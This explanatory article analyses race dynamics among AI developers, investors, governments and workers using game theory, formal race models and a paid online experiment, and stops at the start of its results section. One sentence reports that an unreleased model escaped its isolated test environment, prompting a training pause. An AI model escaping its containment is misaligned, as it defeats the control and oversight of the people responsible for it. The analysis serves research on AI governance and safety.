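# Race dynamics in AI development: how companies, investors, governments, employers and workers keep one another from stopping

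## The actors and the reasoning that links them

Race dynamics in AI development are the pressures that lead companies, governments and individuals to build or adopt AI faster than they would if they could count on others to hold back. Each actor speeds up because it expects its rivals to move fast. Many people who build, fund, govern or use AI say they would prefer a slower pace, but they tend to give the same reason for not slowing down: doing so alone would only give someone else the advantage.

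On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, to slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who lead rival developers, had publicly agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

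Their companies kept building. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 major models between 7 October and 18 November, according to a tally in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the new arrivals on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had raised $20 billion to speed up its work, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. None of this strictly contradicted what the four men had endorsed. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and most of the plan depended on other companies and governments acting too.

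### The chain in outline

Six kinds of actor make up the chain, and each has its own reason for not stopping alone.

- **AI developers** fear rival developers, who could take their customers, their researchers and their influence over the technology during a pause.
- **Investors** fear holding shares in the company that falls behind, and an investor who asks for restraint can expect others to fund the rival.
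- **Governments** fear other governments, above all the United States and China each other, and reason that holding back their own companies would give away an economic and military lead.
- **Employees of AI developers** depend on their employer for pay and shares, and many reason that somebody else would do the same work if they left (the replaceability argument).
- **Adopting businesses**, which buy AI for their own work, fear that competitors will use it to cut costs or work faster.
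- **Workers** depend on employers who require or reward the use of AI, and a worker who refuses alone risks losing out to a colleague who complies.

News coverage of the September statements describes several of these links. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* notes that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time, but are held back by competition among themselves, the large share offerings that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing, and the White House's unwillingness to lose its edge over China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's answer to the proposal, "whoever wins AI wins". The employee link appears in Kim's opinion piece *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, which opens with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic before his stock options vested. His departure also shows that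 employees can still leave when doing so means giving up unvested options.

Two developers, two governments or two competing businesses are rivals, so a model with two similar players fits them fairly well. Employers and workers are linked differently, because they do not compete for the same thing and the employer has power over the worker. The worker may go along simply because they need a wage.

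### Where the idea comes from

The underlying theory is older than the AI industry. Social scientists call a situation a collective action problem when each actor's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. In 1985 the political theorist Jon Elster, building on work by the economist Thomas Schelling, defined it strictly as a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

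Many people in AI learned of the idea from a blog post, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), which describes "multipolar traps". In these traps, competitors pursuing the same goal can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and the rest drop out. Once everyone has made it, their relative positions are roughly what they were before, and all are worse off by whatever they gave up. The title refers to a god said to have received child sacrifices. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the name through Alexander's essay to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and notes that AI researchers have since borrowed it. The argument holds in full only where competition is close to perfect. A company with a comfortable lead or loyal customers can keep some of what it values, and many do.

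In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all then worked at OpenAI, applied collective action theory to AI companies. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not cut safety testing to a minimum. They answered that regulators, courts and customers penalize firms that sell unsafe drugs. These pressures were weaker in AI, they argued, because buyers could not judge how safe a system was, there was little regulation, and much of the harm would fall on third parties. If one company cut its safety work to move faster, its rivals would fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. The companies would end up in much the same positions as before, with riskier products.

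The 2019 paper uses "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while continuing to compete on research, not pausing. It also assumes that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledges that this may be false because a later company can learn from the leader's research at little cost.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A game theory model with two developers, A and B, makes the reasoning exact. Each can hold back, taking the time it thinks safety requires, or race. The numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome, with A's value first.

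| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. B's position is identical, so both race and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A developer that stopped alone would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 3 to 4 by racing.

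Suppose that A and B promise each other to hold back, and nobody can punish a breach. If A believes B, it expects 4 from breaking its word and 3 from keeping it. If A does not believe B, it expects 1 from breaking its word and 0 from keeping it. The promise may change what A expects B to do, but A does better by breaking its word in either case.

Unlike a promise, a penalty can make restraint the better choice for each developer. If any developer that races loses 2 points, racing against a rival that holds back yields 2, which is less than the 3 from restraint, and racing against another racer yields −1, which is less than the 0 from restraint. Holding back is then the dominant strategy, as it would be under any penalty larger than 1 with these payoffs. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) make the corresponding point about real companies, that a developer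 may sincerely intend to keep its safety standards and still come under shareholder pressure to drop them once a competitor pulls ahead.

### The assurance game

Swap the 3s and the 4s and the game changes character.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each developer now likes mutual restraint best. Neither has a dominant strategy, because A does better by holding back if B holds back (4 against 3) and by racing if B races (1 against 0). The two equilibria are mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

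Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B holding back. Askell and colleagues' general rule is that A should hold back if its average payoff from doing so, weighted by *p*, exceeds its average payoff from racing. In the assurance game, the average payoff is 4*p* for holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, for racing, so A does better by holding back when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back yields 3*p* and racing yields 1 + 3*p*, so racing is better whatever the value of *p*. If a promise raises *p* from 40 to 60 per cent, A should therefore switch to holding back in the assurance game but still race in the prisoner's dilemma.

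Even in the assurance game, a promise to hold back can work, but it might not. A developer that secretly plans to race gets 3 instead of 1 if its rival holds back, so it has reason to make the same promise. B's promise alone may therefore do little to persuade A. Outside evidence can persuade A, which is why Amodei described outside evaluators with employee-like access as the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable.

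The required level of trust also depends on how badly a developer fares if it holds back and its rival does not. A developer that thought losing the lead would be a disaster might replace the 0 in the assurance table with −4. A would then need to be more than 83 per cent sure that B would hold back. Both developers still prefer mutual restraint, but moderate distrust is now enough to keep them racing. Askell and colleagues list the harm from holding back alone as one of five factors that determine whether cooperation is likely. The others are trust, the gain from mutual restraint, the temptation to exploit a rival's restraint, and how bad the outcome is when nobody holds back.

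The three authors loosened Elster's definition because distrust can sustain a race that neither side wants. They replaced "regardless of what others do" with "given what we expect others will do", so that the term covers an assurance game stuck in its bad equilibrium as well as the prisoner's dilemma. A repeated prisoner's dilemma may also come to resemble an assurance game, because players can reward restraint and retaliate when others don't show it. Very fast AI progress would make this less likely, since a developer that expects one decisive round has little reason to worry about retaliation in the next.

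The tables ignore that restraint comes in degrees and that a company may misread what its rival is doing. They also leave out everyone except A and B. Suppose each developer that races imposes a loss of 3 on the public. If both race in the prisoner's dilemma, the developers get 2 points in total and the public loses 6, but the numbers in the table stay the same, and so do the developers' choices. The public's loss is an externality, the economists' term for a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts.

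Whether a race is bad for society depends on its externalities, meaning its effects on people outside the race. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but it benefits their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from escaping that kind of competition. If developers instead profit from racing while outsiders bear the harm, the developers have no shared problem to solve, and the remedy has to come from regulators or courts.

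### Wanting to go ahead, and using the rival as an excuse

A developer that cites a rival as its reason to keep building may be caught in either game, or it may simply want to build. For example, if A values mutual racing at 4 and mutual restraint at 2, it would turn down a binding agreement even if B had already signed it.

Public statements show this motive mixed with fear of rivals. In November 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first concerns a rival, and the other two would hold even if Anthropic had no competitors. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue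 building smarter AI".

An actor may also use its rivals as an excuse, falsely claiming that it would stop if they did. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, voiced this suspicion on the day of the September statements. According to Berkowitz, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their appeal as a bid to capture the regulators. The dare is a poor test because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse it, and so would a sincere developer who did not trust its rivals in an assurance game.

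A better test is what a company does once it can verify a rival's restraint, or what it gives up before then. Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A player in an assurance game would do this, but talking about a pause commits a company to little. OpenAI had already gone further in August, when it paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). These delays are short and could reflect a sincere wish for restraint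 or a wish to look responsible, but they count against the claim that a developer can never slow down unless its rivals do.

### Why race dynamics count as a threat model

In a race to develop AI, each actor makes a choice that it can defend given what the others are doing, but together these choices can produce a catastrophe that no actor chose. The race can start without a culprit or a technical fault. Most threat models for AI, which are step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm could happen, begin with one or the other, such as a terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon or a fault that leaves a system pursuing the wrong goal.

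Grey and Segerie argue that racing makes other dangers worse. Haste can give criminals access to powerful capabilities before developers have built defences. It leaves less time to check whether a system behaves as its makers intended, and it can lead to AI being built into essential services before anyone has learned how those services fail. They illustrate this last danger with finance, where trading firms adopted ever faster algorithms to keep up with one another before exchanges had adequate ways to halt trading. This contributed to flash crashes, sudden collapses in prices that the firms did not want.

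## Models of a race between AI developers

A two-by-two game shows how rivals can end up racing, but the modeler chooses the payoffs, and these alone determine whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Formal models of AI races instead derive the payoffs from assumptions about what each developer can choose and how its choices change the odds of winning and the risk of disaster. The modelers then work out which choices form an equilibrium. These models are useful for finding out which assumptions lead to a race, but they are not forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities in them.

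### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the first formal model of a race between AI developers. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

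A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same *s*. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. The gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. Those are one in *n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. Each team keeps cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

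*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least *en*, no team cuts its safety at all.

In the formula, more teams raise the danger because a team's recklessness causes a disaster only if that team wins. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, but it gains as much as before from reducing safety. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If two teams halve their enmity, both choose complete safety.

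Knowing more about rivals can also make things worse. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team needs to cut its safety only far enough to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Let *Δ* be the gap in capability between them and *s* the leader's level of safety. To win, the runner-up would have to set its safety *Δ* below the leader's, for an expected payoff of *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*. The leader chooses that level of safety, so it is less careful when its rival is closer behind.

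Putting *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Public knowledge can, however, be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill counts for little. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the probability of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

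Every team in this model must build AI and chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot see a rival take care and then do the same. A team can therefore use what it knows about its rivals only to work out how much safety it must give up to win.

### More firms, and a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

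They also find that firms may race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well race and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful AGI is worth 40 to the firm that builds it, and that a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for every firm, including any that stayed out. The risk of catastrophe is 25 per cent if one firm races and 30 per cent if two do. A firm racing alone can expect 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 100 = 5, so it goes ahead. If two evenly matched firms race, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and can expect 0.70 × 20 − 0.30 × 100 = −16. Both would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave each of them with 0. But a firm that drops out can expect −25, because it still faces the 25 per cent risk its rival creates and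 has no chance of winning, so both firms stay in.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better for each firm whatever the other does. It also illustrates what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a critical market size, above which firms race even though they no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI but to lose. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, since each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed.

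The result depends on one firm's exit doing little to reduce the danger. If dropping out cut the risk in the example from 30 to 15 per cent, a firm could expect −15 from leaving and −16 from staying, so it would do better to leave. A developer that says its departure would change nothing is claiming that it would not reduce the risk, which is more plausible for the fifth-largest developer than for the leader.

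*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though their expected return is negative. In this model, the follower is certain not to survive and the first mover has a slim chance, so the size of the shared risk does not affect the decision to race.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) derives an explicit formula for the effect of extra competitors. In the model, *N* developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on research. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer wipes out what all of them have at stake. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger for a developer to accept the delay.

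Under a common rule that binds everyone, the developers accept the month if it cuts the total hazard by at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount future income. A developer choosing for itself accepts it only if the same month, taken by all of them, would cut the hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *κ* measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The term *Nr* appears because a developer that slows alone removes only one *N*th of the hazard that all of them would remove together, but still loses a full month. The rest of the formula accounts for how each month of lead improves a developer's chance of winning at the expense of its *N* − 1 rivals. With three developers and Gan's illustrative values, the threshold is 0.25 per cent a month under the common rule and about 8.3 per cent for a developer choosing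 alone.

Gan applies the formula to a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain.

| | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
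| Four racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures rest on assumed inputs, so they are not estimates of real danger. Gan took the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set *κ* so that three racing developers would spend exactly half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The effect of extra developers also depends on how hazard is counted. The table holds the total hazard constant and divides it among the developers. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which cover one to five developers.

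### What happens when one developer slows down

A developer does not necessarily lose by slowing down on its own. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A likely reason is that a slower rival is less of a threat, so competitors gain less from sacrificing safety for speed. The commitment has to be credible because a firm that could quietly speed up again would remain just as threatening.

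Gan's results are less encouraging, because rivals may not slow down when one developer does. The slowdown makes each rival more likely to win the prize, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with three or more evenly matched developers, each further month of lead also adds more to a rival's odds of winning than it did before, which is a reason to speed up. In an even race between *N* developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a developer keeps if it doesn't win. That multiple is zero with two developers, so the rival always slows. It is three with three developers and eight with four.

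A large slowdown has more effect. If one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. But the developer that slowed down would gain by speeding up again.

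### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the models so far, each developer chooses only once, but real companies can watch one another and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each set a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment.

A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, a disaster may strike at a rate called the hazard, permanently ending both firms' profits. Until a disaster occurs, a firm's profits grow at the rate *α* for each unit of its own capability and shrink at the rate *β* for each unit of its rival's, where *α* is larger than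 *β*.

Suppose that both firms begin level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they keep their capabilities at the threshold as it rises. Their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) a year with no risk. At a discount rate of *r*, each firm's future profits are worth

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)),

in multiples of its current annual profit. If both race forever and the hazard above the threshold is a constant *h*, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but the firms may lose everything at any time. Racing is then worth

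1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *h*).

With *r* = 0.15, *α* = 0.20, *β* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.5, joint pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10, and joint racing is worth 1/(0.05 + *h*), where *h* is the yearly hazard. The two are equal when *h* is 5 per cent, which matches the lower of two cutoffs that Fudenberg and Koh derive, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, is 10 per cent a year.

| Annual hazard when racing | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | What the firms can settle into |
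|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

The cutoffs reflect how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing. A firm that slows from full speed to *g* while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth, or 10 percentage points a year. If the rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − *g*)*β* because a weaker competitor takes less of its business, and the net loss is 5 points. At a hazard below 5 per cent, the lost profit outweighs the added safety even if both firms slow. Between 5 and 10 per cent, slowing is worthwhile only if both firms do it. Above 10 per cent, a firm that is ahead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. The firm has to be ahead because the leader's capability sets the risk, so a firm level with a racing rival cannot make either of them safer by slowing down.

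In the middle range of hazards, the firms are in an assurance game. Both prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. At lower hazards, both would reject a binding agreement to pace, so they face no dilemma. "Lower" here means low compared with the profits from going faster. A hazard of 3 per cent a year amounts to a 26 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, and the firms in the example would still rather race.

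Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth while they wait for it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 5 to 2 per cent and the upper cutoff from 10 to 4 per cent. At a hazard of 3 per cent, the firms would certainly race under the old cutoffs but can pace under the new ones.

The firms' choice also depends on where they start. If capabilities are already above the threshold, the firms must pause until safety catches up, and they still face the hazard while they wait. In the example, with a hazard of 8 per cent, a pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 2.3 years. Firms that would need a longer pause would race on, even though they would have chosen to pace if they had begun earlier. A developer's claim that it is too late to slow down can therefore be true in this model, but only as a claim about profits,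 not safety.

### Secrecy and trust

The firms in the example see each other's progress immediately. Real developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see only part of their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a period *L* during which a firm's latest progress stays hidden and earns nothing. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead if the rival then races too.

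Hidden progress makes no difference below the lower cutoff, where the firms race anyway. Pacing can survive any delay above the upper cutoff, but between the cutoffs it is an equilibrium only if *L* is short enough. With the numbers above, the limit on *L* is about eight years for a hazard of 8 per cent but only about one year for 5.5 per cent. Secrecy is most damaging when pacing is only slightly better than racing, because even a modest head start then outweighs the benefit of restraint. Beyond the limit, secrecy turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms still prefer joint pacing but each would gain by cheating.

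An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), looks more closely at trust. It cites an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the paper's model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its own development poses no further risk.

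If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop even if it were the only one still developing and its rival stayed at the same level. Either firm can stop there knowing that the other will immediately do the same. But the firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain.

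Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. When it is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race to the end, and when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can backfire in the intermediate case. A firm that knows it would soon learn if its rival stopped may prefer to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring removes this problem, because waiting then brings almost no advantage.

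These findings seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information increased the danger. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reward restraint and respond to a breach. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how close a rival is but cannot respond to its restraint, so a close rival only gives them a reason to take more risk. Telling rivals how capable a company's AI models are may therefore be harmful if nothing else changes, but helpful if the companies are trying to keep an agreement.

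Gan considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes all its capability findings at once. No developer can then get ahead, and research by any of them brings the danger closer for all at the same rate as it brings the benefits. Developers therefore slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. This result holds only if they publish everything immediately. A delay gives the publisher a temporary lead, and private research brings back the race. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out.

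### Developers that copy one another

Companies often imitate whatever seems to work for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population by imitation. Developers race in pairs. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays for its precautions. An unsafe developer moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that destroys its winnings. A conditional developer starts out safe and then copies its opponent's previous move.

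Suppose the final prize is large and close. Unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. As a group they do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which is the same as

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safety spreads by imitation only at a higher level of risk,

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The gap arises because an unsafe developer that competes against a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, while two safe developers share the prize. Averaging over both kinds of opponent therefore overstates how well unsafe developers do when all developers are unsafe.

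If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development spreads when the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, and the developers are better off for it. When the risk is above 78 per cent, safe development spreads without outside pressure. Between 33 and 78 per cent, all the developers would gain from being safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

If the final prize is many rounds away, the income earned along the way matters more, and the safe and conditional strategies come to dominate when setbacks or detection are likely enough. The conditional strategy does especially well when outsiders seldom detect unsafe work, because the developers then punish unsafe work themselves. Developers' beliefs about how soon the decisive prize will arrive may therefore affect their behaviour as much as their beliefs about the danger. For example, a company that publicly predicts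 a breakthrough within two years gives its rivals a reason to cut corners on safety now.

### Where the models disagree

In the models of Han and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, developers prefer to race when the risk is low enough and show restraint when it is high enough. The models differ at intermediate levels of risk. In Han and colleagues' model, developers face a dilemma when the prize is close, and imitation pulls them away from safety even if most of them start out safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with open capabilities, only distrust keeps the two firms from pacing themselves, and they could settle on pacing if each expected the other to. Developers in Gan's model also face a dilemma, because any of them would gain by breaking a promise to move at the common pace.

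Much of this disagreement depends on whether a rival can see a breach and respond in time. Gan's developers fix their research shares for the whole race, so cheating brings no retaliation. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, cheating is unattractive because the rival notices. In the case with hidden capabilities, the same firms can move from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma as the delay in noticing a breach grows. Which game real developers are in is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may change if they learn to hide their progress better or if outside evaluators reveal it sooner.

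The models also differ on the effect of greater danger. It favours restraint in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because firms that pace together avoid the risk, but it makes no difference in the suicide region, where a firm that waits is doomed anyway. The latter result depends heavily on the assumption that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. That might be reasonable for a government that expects a hostile state to gain overwhelming power, but it is harder to defend for a company whose worst commercial outcome is to be bought by a competitor.

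Competition can delay AI deployment as well as hasten it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms deploy too early when the first mover has an advantage, and that this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. Firms may instead wait to learn from a rival's experiments, in which case too few enter the market. A race therefore occurs only if the advantage of moving first outweighs the advantage of learning from a rival.

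### What the models leave out

The most important omission from these models is harm to people other than the developers. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to support if the firms took social losses into account. Gan's common rule likewise maximizes the developers' joint payoff, and Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average payoff of the developers in the race. A finding in these models that racing is the better outcome therefore means only that it is better for the developers.

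In the worked example, at a hazard of 3 per cent, each firm gains 2.5 years' worth of its current profit from joint racing, so the two together gain 5. With future losses discounted at the same 15 per cent rate, the expected harm from the disaster is 0.03/(0.15 + 0.03), or one sixth, of the harm it would do if it happened. The expected harm therefore outweighs the firms' combined gain if the disaster would cost the public more than 30 years of one firm's current profit. A catastrophe on the scale that developers themselves warn about would far exceed that. The calculation ignores the benefits to customers of faster progress, as the models mostly do, and these could outweigh the harm from a smaller disaster.

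The firms in these models also agree on the size of the risk, but real developers do not. Suppose one firm in the example puts the hazard at 3 per cent and the other at 8 per cent. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would like to pace, but at 8 per cent its best response to a rival that always races is to race as well. The less worried firm therefore sets the speed for both, even if its estimate is wrong.

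Finally, each developer in these models is a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. No investor can withdraw money, no government can penalize haste, and no employee can refuse to do the work. Their actions could change the numbers on which the results depend. For example, an investor who insists on quick returns raises the discount rate *r*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this makes pacing harder to sustain when the hazard grows with the distance above the safety threshold, because an impatient firm gives less weight to the greater dangers later in the race. Han and colleagues allow for mistakes when developers copy one another, but in most of the models decision-makers follow their incentives without error, an assumption that experiments with human players can test.

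## What people and AI companies do when a rival moves ahead

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment on how people respond to a rival, in which paid volunteers played a simplified AI race. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, 340 finished. Players competed in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

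In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Each round also paid a small amount. Two safe players got 1.0 unit each and two unsafe players got 2.0 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe development carried a risk only at the end, when the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same risk, but the loser of a race faced none.

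### Which game the players were in

Within a round, unsafe development is the dominant strategy, as racing is in the prisoner's dilemma. But two unsafe players earn twice as much as two safe ones, so they have no reason to regret their choices. Game theorists call this a Deadlock game. A developer that would turn down a binding agreement because it wants to build is in a similar position.

The risk of a setback changes how many units players can expect over a whole race. The table shows these expected totals for a race of average length, nine rounds, if both players stick to one option throughout. The last column shows how often the real players chose the unsafe option after the first round.

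| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two unsafe players still do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best by matching the other, which makes the race an assurance game. The race would be a prisoner's dilemma only at a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 per cent, and no group played in that range.

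Real players could also switch between options, which makes mutual safety less stable than it looks in the table. If one player always plays safe, the other can win the race by half a step, at little risk, with a single unsafe move. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium strategy in any of the three groups.

### How the players behaved

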